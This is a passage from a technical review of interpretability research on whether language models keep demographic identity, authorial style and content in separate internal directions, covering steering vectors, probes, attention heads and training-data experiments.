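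Yan and colleagues then averaged the vectors for each attribute and removed the resulting direction while the model wrote its recommendations. This significantly reduced recommendations of films stereotypically associated with the target attribute in 7 of 18 cases, and in 3 of those the other attribute's films were unaffected. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction reduced the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share of race-stereotyped ones. In Qwen3-8B, however, the shares of race-stereotyped and age-stereotyped films fell together. Some of these interventions subtracted up to five times the component along the direction, which is closer to steering the model the opposite way than to erasing that component. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate a demographic signal from the topics that carry it.

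### Different cues for the same group

If a model stored race as one direction and used it to adapt its replies, any cue to a user's race should change those replies in a similar way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race through first names, explicit labels, earlier chats by real users, or a translation of the request into African American English. They measured how each type of cue changed the answer to each request, compared with the answer without a cue, and then correlated these changes across cue types.

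| Cues compared, same group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Chat histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Chat histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The type of cue mattered more than the group. Changes for Black and White users with the same type of cue had a correlation of about 0.98, while changes for the same group with different types of cue had an average correlation of 0.66. This suggests that much of the change was unrelated to race. For example, names and labels both appeared in a note about the user before the request, and any such note might affect the answer. Only the dialect cue involved rewording the request itself, which may partly explain why it diverged the most.

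Comparing Black with White users for each cue removes some of these shared effects, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model still favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, explicit statements and chat histories in seven models, but not dialect. Average responses were strongly correlated across these cues, but the differences between groups depended on which cue the researchers used.

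Cues also vary in how clearly they signal a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.4% of cases from explicit labels, 14.5% from dialect, 5–11% from names and less than 2% from chat histories. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from the dialect, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. A model's stated guess is an imperfect guide to what it represents, but this result suggests that a way of writing can affect replies without any inference about the writer's race. (Models may also infer a group when there is no name to go on. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models always identified the group from the strongest cues in anonymised résumés, but only 9–69% of the time from the faintest.)

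One reply is that these cues do share an identity signal but also carry other information. A name can indicate class, a chat history has a topic, and dialect often affects formality. Suppose that each cue adds

v = a g + b

where g is the direction for the group, a is how strongly the cue signals it, and b is everything else the cue carries. Let an explicit label add g + 0.5x, and dialect add 0.3g + d, where g, x and d have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is

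0.3 / (√1.25 × √1.09) ≈ 0.26

Although both cues contain the same identity direction, their vectors are far apart and could easily have different effects on the output. Different behaviour therefore doesn't refute a shared direction. But calling a vector computed from a single type of cue "the identity direction" would be misleading, because most of that vector could be b. In the dialect example, over 90% of the squared length is unrelated to the group.

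Some evidence supports this reply. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level, which differed considerably between cues, predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. Once they accounted for reading level and the model's own guess about race, the race the cue was meant to signal had no significant additional effect in any combination. They also cite Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), who found that the topic of earlier messages was an important predictor of the advice a model gave.

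Similar mixing appears inside models when a text mentions a group. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared direct mentions of race in clinical notes, such as "AA female", with indirect ones, such as a patient's language or country of origin. They converted directions in the activations into the words they promote. For Black patients in Llama 3.1 8B, direct mentions gave "black" and "African", while indirect mentions gave "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For White patients, indirect mentions gave "Russia" and "Moscow". A direction labelled "White" could therefore largely represent Russia if the training examples mentioned Russian patients.

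### A map of groups that the answers barely use

A model may also need to represent a group in order to simulate its members, as when researchers ask it to predict survey answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether Mistral-7B arranges groups according to their real opinions. The study covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18–29, and used surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel:

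1. For each pair of groups, calculate how far apart their real answers are. The measure, Wasserstein distance, is the amount of one group's answers that would have to move to match the other's, multiplied by how far they would have to move along the answer scale. Average this over up to 300 questions.
2. Give the model a description of each group and record its activations at 1,089 places. These include the residual stream and 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.
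3. At each place, measure the cosine distance between every pair of groups.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking pairs of groups by how much their opinions differ gives the same order as ranking them by how far apart they are inside the model. The best of a thousand heads will score well partly by luck. The scores in the second column below correct for this because the heads were chosen on one part of the data and tested on another. The scores in the first column are uncorrected.

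| Attributes that define the groups | Best residual-stream location | Best attention head, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |

One head in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six types of group. This is partly because groups with similar descriptions also tend to have similar opinions, as with "30–49" and "50–64". After Robbani controlled for word similarity, the head's correlations were 0.35–0.59 for five types, but the correlation for the sixth, race and religion, was 0.23 and no longer significant. Results for that type also depended heavily on how the prompt described the group. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, attention heads again did better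 than the residual stream, and race and religion again had the weakest results.

The model hardly used this map in its answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real ones, while the total error was about 0.37. Robbani describes this as identity swaps moving predictions by less than 2% of their error. The calculation measures only movement towards the right answers, so a large change in another direction could also give a result near zero. But in one example, where two age groups really differed by 11 percentage points, swapping the persona moved the prediction by only 1.7 points.

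Robbani also copied the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 from one group's prompt into another's. Only the effect for race and ideology, which had one of the least accurate maps, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Six types of group are too few to establish how a map's accuracy relates to the effect on the answers, but the result shows that an accurate map doesn't guarantee a strong effect.

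A probe that read the map directly from the layer-11 head predicted the survey answers 21–31% more accurately than the model's own replies did. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question worked better still, and the probe was almost useless for ranking the groups on any single question. The map is accurate only when averaged over many questions.

*Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) also distinguishes the representation of demographic information from its causal effect. Two other studies suggest a similar gap between what a model represents and what it writes. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), the user's demographics affected a model's internal estimate of their expertise more than they affected its replies. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) bears more directly on style because it had a model write academic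 text as people of different nationalities. The model's activations distinguished nationalities by rhetorical patterns, but these differences weren't statistically detectable in the generated text as a whole.

The film recommendations and Robbani's survey predictions don't contradict each other, because they involved different tasks and different kinds of identity. The recommendations involved cues about the user, while the survey predictions required the model to simulate a group. Robbani's prompts also named every group in words, so even a perfect map of those groups wouldn't show whether the model connects them with a way of writing.

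### What remains after deleting names

To look for a less obvious connection, researchers can delete the explicit clues from a text and test whether a probe can still identify the group. Feng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), using stories and news articles that 12 models wrote in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. They converted each text into a vector with a separate model, multilingual E5, and trained a probe to predict the main character's gender. They then repeated the test after deleting the character's name and directly gendered words. The table gives the probe's AUC.

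| Language and genre | Full text | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |

The probe's accuracy barely changed in French because French grammar marks gender repeatedly. In *une avocate fatiguée* ("a tired lawyer"), the article, noun and adjective all show that the lawyer is a woman, so deleting a name and a few gendered words leaves many clues. In English and Chinese, the probe lost most of its accuracy but still did better than chance. It may have detected differences in how the models portray women and men. In one pair of stories about children who wanted to be lawyers, the girl held a pretend trial at home and the boy held his at school. The probe may also have used the character's occupation,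 for example by predicting that a nurse is a woman.

These results describe the text, because the probe never used the activations of the models that wrote it. They also concern a character's gender, which needn't match the writer's gender or style. But the same deletions could be useful for testing a user's messages. If a probe on a model's activations could still identify the user's group after names, topics and gendered words were removed, style would be a more likely explanation.

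### Four kinds of separation, one missing experiment

Only one of the four senses of "separate", readability, is well supported for identity and writing style. Probes can recover both a user's stated gender and the wording of a request. The experiment that crossed wording with names reported accuracies rather than the angles between directions, so whether identity and style have distinct directions is unknown.

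Erasure is also untested for demographic identity and writing style. Yan and colleagues suppressed demographic directions, but they looked at recommendations and didn't check whether the user's group or style could still be read from the representations afterwards. Chen and colleagues' steering results suggest that changing the model's representation of a user also changes the style of its replies. However, a model that stored age and style separately might still choose simpler words for a child, so the change in style could come from adaptation learned in training rather than overlap between the directions.

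Much of the missing experiment could use existing materials. Researchers could train a gender probe on stated identities, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did, and apply it to Van Koevering and Field's rewritten requests without any names. If hedged requests received higher "female" scores, the model would probably be associating that style with women. Researchers could then erase the gender direction and test whether the wording could still be decoded from the model's representations, which would show whether the association could be removed without losing the style. Messages from real people would also need to be tested, because GPT-4's rewrites may reflect a stereotype of how women write, and because individual authors have habits that no demographic group shares.

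## Can an author's voice be separated from the author's subject matter?

Writers tend to return to the same subjects, so an author's favourite topics can easily be confused with the author's voice. Suppose a gardening columnist and a tax adviser write in the same style. The columnist writes about gardens in 90% of her texts and about tax in the rest, and the adviser does the reverse. A classifier that uses only the subject will identify the right author 90% of the time, even though their styles are identical. Subtracting the adviser's average activation from the columnist's would give a vector that makes a model write about gardens.

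Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, state the problem formally. In a simplified form, the probability that author a produces text t is

T(t) = Σ C(c) × S(t | c)

where C(c) is how often the author writes about content c, and S(t | c) is how likely the author is to express that content as t. The author's style is S, but researchers can observe only T. To separate the two, they would need to know how the columnist writes about tax, and most authors leave few texts of that kind.

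### Embeddings that ignore the topic

An early remedy was to choose training examples in which topic didn't help the model identify the author. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) trained a style embedding, a model that turns a text into a vector, to recognise whether Reddit texts share an author, using pairs matched for topic. If two people's comments are about the same football match, for example, the model can tell them apart only by how they write. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead used synthetic near-paraphrases, which vary the style while keeping the content almost constant.

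These embeddings are now common measures of style but are poor at identifying authors. Wang and colleagues tested two content-independent embeddings, one of them StyleDistance, on news articles by 50 writers with overlapping topics. The embeddings identified the right writer 4.3% and 8.0% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same writers scored 67.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing content so aggressively discards information that helps to identify authors. However, fine-tuning also lets a model learn these particular writers' habits, so the gap doesn't show that voice depends on content.

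### Style vectors and what readers notice

Work on steering began with styles broader than a single author's. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) computed difference-of-means vectors contrasting each style with the others in the same dataset. They used Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, with restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and lines of Shakespeare paired with modern translations.

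The vector for positive reviews also made the model write about food. When asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the steered model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Negative reviews are about restaurants too, so subtracting their mean should have removed the subject. Perhaps happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones more about the service, which would leave food in the difference of means.

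The Shakespeare pairs avoid that problem because both versions have the same content. But when Konen and colleagues asked for a definition of happiness, steering towards Shakespeare produced an answer about a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord", while steering towards modern English produced one about contentment and a sense of purpose. Even a vector that captures only style may not prevent this, because a model that has started writing archaic English tends to continue with the ideas that usually accompany it.

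Konen and colleagues found that steering barely changed the sentiment or emotion of answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. They did not score the answers for accuracy.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether people notice the change. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions, each at eight strengths, including zero. Each of 190 participants read the 48 texts generated from one of 19 prompts, and rated every text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table gives average ratings for three of the emotions.

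| Steering strength | Anger: intensity / comprehensibility | Disgust: intensity / comprehensibility | Fear: intensity / comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 / 5.91 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 / 4.10 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

Joy and sadness also increased, but surprise did not. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, beyond which the text becomes harder to understand. At that strength, the three emotions in the table rose by only 0.7 to 1.3 points.

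Diallo and colleagues compare style to a filter that leaves the facts unchanged, but in one of their examples, steering changed the story as well as the tone. Without steering, the model described a 1980s family that eats bacon for breakfast and spaghetti for dinner and plays board games. Steered towards anger, it described children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother who does the laundry by hand. The prompt left the model free to invent the family, so neither version is false. The participants' ratings didn't cover the change in story.

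### Subtracting a neutral answer

To capture one person's style, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, compare each of a user's past texts with a neutral answer to the same prompt. The prompt x might be a news article and the user's text y the headline they wrote for it. GPT-3.5 then writes its own headline ŷ. The user's vector, which Zhang and colleagues call a StyleVector, is the average difference

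s = (1/n) Σ [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)]

where h is the activation at the last token and n is the number of past texts.

The subtraction removes only the content that the prompt determines. When the prompt includes a whole article, the user's headline and GPT-3.5's must both be about that article. But if the prompt gives only a topic for a long post, the user adds facts and opinions that GPT-3.5's answer lacks, and these remain in the vector.

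StyleVector, applied to Llama 2 7B, scored higher on all six writing tasks than retrieving the user's old texts or fine-tuning a separate model for each user. Compared with no personalisation, it raised one measure of word overlap with the user's real text from 0.251 to 0.283 for tweets but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for scientific abstracts. Word overlap is an ambiguous measure of style, because the right subject words raise it as much as the right style does.

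Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish each user's texts from GPT-3.5's answers. The AUC was above 0.85 at every layer, which they take as evidence that the model encodes the user's style throughout. A probe that only distinguished human from machine writing could do equally well. If the vectors also contain the difference between human and machine writing, much of each "personal" vector will be the same for all users. Steering with another user's vector would show how much the personal part adds.

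In one example, a user who wrote headlines about child safety often used a colon followed by "Tips for", and StyleVector reproduced this habit in "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". After GPT rewrote the old headlines without colons, the new vector produced "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". The colon is clearly a matter of style, but "Tips" is harder to classify because it is both a favourite word and a decision to give advice.

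### One author, several aspects

Rewriting the author's own text gives a closer match than answering the same prompt, because the rewrite can keep the author's facts as well as the topic. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, use such rewrites to build a separate vector for each aspect of a style:

1. Take a sample of the author's writing.
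2. Have the model rewrite it four times with the opposite value of one aspect, such as literal language instead of figurative, while keeping the meaning.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of each text, subtract each rewrite's average from the original's, and average the four differences.
4. Repeat this for the other aspects and merge the vectors.

They tried seven aspects and kept four for the main experiments: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. The rewrites often changed more than the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 scored how much each rewrite changed six aspects. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites for vocabulary and 93.5% of those for tone, but in only 50.5% of those for figurative language and 25.5% of those for structure.

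Every pair of aspect vectors had a positive cosine similarity. Tran and colleagues interpret the vectors' main common direction as a shared "authorship backbone". After they removed it, 60% of the pairs had negative similarities, so they conclude that the aspects also conflict.

The method produces some of this pattern. Every subtraction uses the author's original text, much as the English-to-French and English-to-German directions both use English, and this alone makes the vectors similar. A model also wrote all the rewrites, so the common direction could again partly reflect the difference between human and machine writing, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. Negative similarities are also expected once the common direction is removed, because the remainders roughly sum to zero. Six vectors of equal length that sum to zero must have an average pairwise cosine similarity of −0.2.

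Steering provides better evidence that the remainders matter. Tran and colleagues kept the common direction fixed and varied how much of the merged remainders they added. They used the topic-matched embedding of Wegmann and colleagues to measure similarity to the author's style.

| Amount of the remainders added | Style score |
|---|---|
| −1 (reversed) | 0.153 |
| 0 (common direction only) | 0.267 |
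| 1 | 0.339 |
| 1.5 | 0.359 |

The remainders therefore contain information about the author's style, although steering with them alone gave a negative score.

A small example shows why averaging loses some of this information. Let the tone vector be (1, 0.8) and the structure vector (1, −0.6), where the first number is the common part and the second is the remainder. Their average is (1, 0.1), so the remainders have almost disappeared. Tran and colleagues instead use a weighted sum that favours larger entries. If each entry's weight is its share of the total size in that position, the second number becomes

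(0.8 / 1.4) × 0.8 − (0.6 / 1.4) × 0.6 = 0.2

The result is (1, 0.2), which keeps twice as much of the difference. The full method also gives more weight to aspects that agree with the others. On development texts it scored 0.485, compared with 0.442 for the plain average of four aspects. Figurative language, the best single aspect, scored 0.463 on its own, which was better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the full method.

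### How copying and length inflate style scores

Tran and colleagues then rewrote texts by some authors in the style of others. The table shows results for 3,600 pairs, each matching a Reddit text with a target author. All the systems used Qwen3-4B except TinyStyler, a smaller model trained for this task. The style score comes from LUAR, an embedding trained to recognise authors. Overlap measures the wording shared with the target author's sample, and length is relative to the source text.

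| Method | Style | Meaning kept | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to imitate the sample | 0.770 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Prompt with a description of the style | 0.651 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| Style vector as in Konen and colleagues | 0.651 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| Single vector, author minus neutral text | 0.660 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
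| Merged aspect vectors | 0.665 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The simple prompt has the highest style score because the model copied the author's sample, including its subject matter. Length can raise a score too, because a longer text gives the embedding more evidence of style. A style score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the text's length and how much it overlaps with the author's sample.

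Among the systems that did not copy heavily, merged aspect vectors had the highest style score. They beat a single vector only slightly on style but kept the meaning noticeably better. TinyStyler scored higher on the topic-matched embedding (0.788 against 0.678), but this measure may favour it because it uses embeddings of that kind to generate its text.

Human readers compared the merged vectors with TinyStyler on style, using 70 of the shortest examples. They preferred the merged vectors in 114 judgments and TinyStyler in 71, and called 25 a tie. When the task was only to make text more or less formal, GPT-4.1 picked the two systems about equally often. This result fits the claim that treating aspects of style separately helps mainly when a style has several parts.

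### Learning a style with the content projected out

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from the other side with EDITORS, which looks for directions that represent content and removes them before the model learns the style:

1. A language model rewrites each author's passages as plain statements that keep the people, events and claims.
2. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights, to predict these statements.
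3. They find the k input directions to which the adapter responds most strongly and collect them in a matrix V.
4. They replace each activation x that enters selected attention layers with x − VVᵀx, which removes those directions, and train a second adapter on the original passages.

The second adapter can learn either to identify authors or to imitate them. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B identified the right author.

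| Texts | Ordinary fine-tuning | EDITORS |
|---|---|---|
| News, 50 authors | 67.3% | 80.4% |
| Blogs, 50 authors | 65.3% | 83.8% |
| Literature, 30 authors | 75.7% | 82.3% |

Accuracy also improved in six other models, by an average of 3 points in the smallest language model and 19 in Gemma 2 9B. If subject matter were the most reliable clue to authorship, removing it should have lowered these scores, so the models had probably learned topic cues during ordinary fine-tuning, and those cues didn't generalise well.

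That still doesn't show that what remains is purely style. The removed directions may include some style, because the plain statements are written in flat machine prose. Other traces of content probably remain. A stronger test would compare authors writing about the same content, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such dataset.

In the imitation task, models wrote about a given subject in the style of one of the 30 literary authors. Six classifiers judged whether each passage sounded like the target author, and two language models judged whether it followed the request. All scores are out of 100.

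| Method | Style | Requested content | Overlap with the author's training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the author | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| ASTRAPOP, trained with style rewards | 46.0 | 3.7 | 27.1 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Four of the six style classifiers were built with EDITORS, but the other two also ranked it first. EDITORS followed the request much less reliably than GPT-4, but GPT-4 barely imitated the authors.

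Varying k, the number of content directions removed, gives more direct evidence of separation. When Wang and colleagues removed 16 directions instead of 4, the score for requested content rose from 54.7 to 69.5 and overlap with the training texts fell from 29.4 to 25.1, while the style score changed little. In another comparison, they started from an adapter that had already been trained on the author's original passages. The style score was almost the same (54.1), but the content score fell to 39.2 and the overlap rose to 45.6. Two models can therefore get similar style scores from a classifier even when one of them is largely repeating the author's material.

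One request was for a story about stranded people who work together to survive, in the style of the American novelist Hamlin Garland. All six classifiers attributed the EDITORS version to Garland. Its narrator is a tramp travelling with two Canadians, though the request didn't mention these details. The classifiers may have relied on Garland's style, or on types of characters that they link to his books.

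### Heads for style and heads for truth

If a few components of a model produced its style, researchers could change those and leave the rest alone. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such components using six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each persona at every layer and found that its direction changed sharply after one attention layer. They scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the layer's persona vector. The same three heads stood out for all six personas in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads.

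Steering only these heads usually gave a better balance between a strong persona and coherent text than steering the residual stream. It scored best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Switching off these and other high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply weakened the personas but left scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, almost unchanged.

However, MMLU is a weak check on facts in running text. In the same study, strongly steering the residual stream made the text incoherent, but MMLU scores stayed stable. The personas are also not authors, and one of them was designed to invent information, so these heads affect more than style. In two larger models, similar heads were spread over several layers. When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful personas, steering the heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream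 did.

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, found a more direct conflict between style and facts. They asked a model which birds can add numbers as well as humans. When they steered it towards Shakespearean English, the model replied that birds had been documented doing so.

To find the cause, the researchers computed two difference vectors in each attention head, one for stylised minus ordinary answers and one for true minus false answers. The two vectors overlapped more in heads that were sensitive to both style and truth than in other heads. Vectors from different heads were nearly perpendicular, but this comparison is not very informative because each head has its own coordinates.

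The StyliTruth method removes the style component from the truth vectors, then steers along both the style vectors and the edited truth vectors. Suppose that in one head the style direction is (1, 0) and the truth direction is (−0.6, 0.8). A step of 1 along the style direction moves the activation 0.6 away from truth. Removing the style component from the truth direction leaves (0, 1) after rescaling. A step of 0.75 along this new direction adds back 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of truth without changing the style. StyliTruth can therefore correct for the style vector's effect on truth while leaving the style intact, but it doesn't prevent that effect.

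### Changing the voice and keeping the facts

Someone who wants a report in a particular author's voice should start with a finished text, because an open prompt lets the model change the story along with the tone. The style vector should come from texts matched as closely as possible for content. Even then, it may contain the difference between human and machine writing. A second author can help to remove it:

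(A − rewrite of A) − (B − rewrite of B)

If the rewrites remove both authors' styles and add the same machine style, the machine style cancels out, leaving the difference between the two voices.

The facts need a separate check. A general measure of similarity in meaning may rate "birds can add" and "birds can't add" as nearly the same, because they share almost all their words. Listing the claims in the original and looking for each one in the new version would be safer.

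Some parts of a voice can't be changed without changing the content. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, figurative language was the most effective single aspect for imitating an author, but half of the rewrites meant to change it changed another aspect more. Vocabulary was the easiest aspect to isolate but one of the least effective for imitation. Perspective can also depend on content. If an author always writes as an eyewitness, a news report in that author's voice needs a narrator who was there, and the original may not have had one.

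## How much of the entanglement comes from the training data?

In training data, authorship is correlated with subject, dialect with speaker, and culture with language. These correlations are the obvious explanation for entanglement. If they are the cause, attributes that often occur together should be the most entangled, and training on text in which those attributes vary independently should reduce the entanglement.

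Entanglement may also arise because the model has too few dimensions to keep every feature's direction separate, so some directions overlap. If so, even unrelated attributes should interfere with each other, and a wider model trained on the same text should show less entanglement.

The entanglement could also come from the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot. Developers train the model on demonstrations of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. If this stage ties a style to a persona or group, the two should be separate in the base model but entangled in the chatbot.

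### Guessing the writer helps prediction

Suppose teenagers wrote 20% of a collection of short messages. They used "u" for "you" in 30% of theirs, while adults did so in 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a teenager wrote a message containing "u" is

P(teenager | "u") = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6

Suppose also that the next word is "homework" in 10% of the teenagers' messages and 1% of the adults', however they spell "you". A model that ignored the spelling would give "homework" a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 2.8%. A model that used the spelling as evidence of age would give it 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 6.4%, which is how often "homework" follows "u". Training on next-token prediction favors the more accurate probability, so the model learns to infer age from style without any age labels.

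The correlation is therefore useful to the model, but using it doesn't require storing tone and age in overlapping directions. The model could store casual spelling along a direction s and the probability of a teenage writer along a perpendicular direction g. That probability is 0.6 after "u" and 0.16 after "you", so subtracting the "you" activation from the "u" activation gives s + 0.44g. This vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with g, even though the model stores the two attributes separately.

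As in the crossed design for dialect, balancing the groups wouldn't remove the g component, but stating the writer's age in each message should.

### No guarantee of separate factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that no method can guarantee to recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let tone t and age a be independent, each with the same bell-shaped distribution, and define

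u = (t + a)/√2 and w = (t − a)/√2

Then u and w are also independent and have the same distribution as t and a. They could produce any data that t and a could, so we can't tell from the data alone which pair is the real one.

This result means we can't assume that language models separate style from identity, but it doesn't show that they must entangle the two. Their architecture and training method make some solutions more likely than others, and some of their data is in effect labelled, because writers often mention their own age or nationality. Researchers also use labelled texts to look for directions. In the example above, tone and age still lie at right angles in the (u, w) coordinates, where a linear probe could find both. The theorem also allows curved mixtures of the two, which would be harder to undo. But it assumes that the factors are independent, and style and group usually aren't.

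In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove, for a simplified model of text, that next-token prediction and gradient descent (the usual training procedure) favour representing concepts as directions, and that unrelated concepts tend to get perpendicular ones. In their simulations, even related concepts were nearly perpendicular when the model had enough dimensions. This is a reason for optimism about separating style from identity, but the simulated relationships were weak. The researchers drew every conditional probability at random between 0.3 and 0.7, so one concept typically changed the probability of another by only about 13 percentage points, whereas a dialect can be a much stronger clue to who is speaking.

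### Experiments that change the training data

Evidence about causes has to come mainly from experiments that train new models on altered data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242. In the trained model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers made each process depend on the outputs of the ones before it, the model still represented them separately.

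Correlated attributes can therefore have their own directions. But the theory behind the experiment requires that, given the tokens seen so far, the model's uncertainty about one attribute is independent of its uncertainty about the other. A single "u" might break this condition, because it could come from a casual teenager or from a formal adult who made a typing error. Separate scores for tone and age can't represent that these are the two likely combinations.

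Shai and colleagues broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. With 20% replaced, the model still used roughly the number of dimensions needed to track the processes separately, although doing so made its predictions worse. With more noise, models first learned the separate representation and only later added dimensions for the links between processes. So these models were biased towards separation, at least on artificial data.

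Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, found that correlations can nevertheless divide a model's representations. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on invented facts, such as a person's city of birth, written in two invented languages. The languages shared the names of people and cities but, by default, no other words. Some cities happened to appear more often in one language, so the researchers made two versions of the data:

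- The balanced version added new facts in whichever language mentioned a city less often.
- The imbalanced version added the same facts in whichever language already mentioned it more often.

The models trained on imbalanced data were worse at recalling a fact in one language after learning it only in the other. Their activations for the same fact also differed more between languages. Both versions of the data contained the same number of examples, so the correlation between language and city must have caused these differences.

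The division also depended on how easy the languages were to tell apart. In models that read one character at a time, writing the second language in capitals made recall across languages worse. Blum and colleagues explain both results by the order of learning. Before a model has memorised where each person was born, it can improve its guesses about cities by recognising the language. The language remained detectable in the activations even after it had stopped being useful.

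If style works in the same way, the styles most at risk of entanglement are those that are easy to recognise and strongly predict what people write about, which could include a dialect with distinctive spellings. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on tweets, described earlier, also suggests this, since their classifier's gap between dialects grew with the correlation between dialect and happiness. However, they measured the classifier's accuracy, and Blum and colleagues measured how similar the activations for a fact were in two languages, so neither study measured the angle between a style and a group.

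In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English words. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They rotated each pair of models' representations into matching coordinates, then compared where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" fell between red and white. In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed from an English-only model more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another. The differences were largest in the middle layers.

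The second language may not explain all of this. In half the comparisons, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the English-only one, and in the other half it trained on half as much English. Either difference could also move concepts. However, different second languages sometimes moved the same concept in opposite directions, which is harder to explain by the amount of training.

### Comparisons of existing models

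Comparisons of finished models involve larger and more realistic systems, but the models differ in many ways besides their data. Kim and Lee, whose probes identified languages with high accuracy, also assigned each token in the vocabulary to the language whose probe direction was most similar to the token's output vector. Of the tokens assigned to Chinese, 16.4% were actually Chinese in models with about 20% Chinese in their pretraining text, compared with 3.9% in models with less than 5%.

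Kim and Lee conclude that the pretraining mix shapes the geometry of representations. But they compare two model families, Qwen and Llama, which also have different vocabularies. A random direction would score about the share of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, so a larger share could raise the score by itself. The link between a language's share of web text and its Assistant Axis is also correlational, though it appeared across 31 languages within one model.

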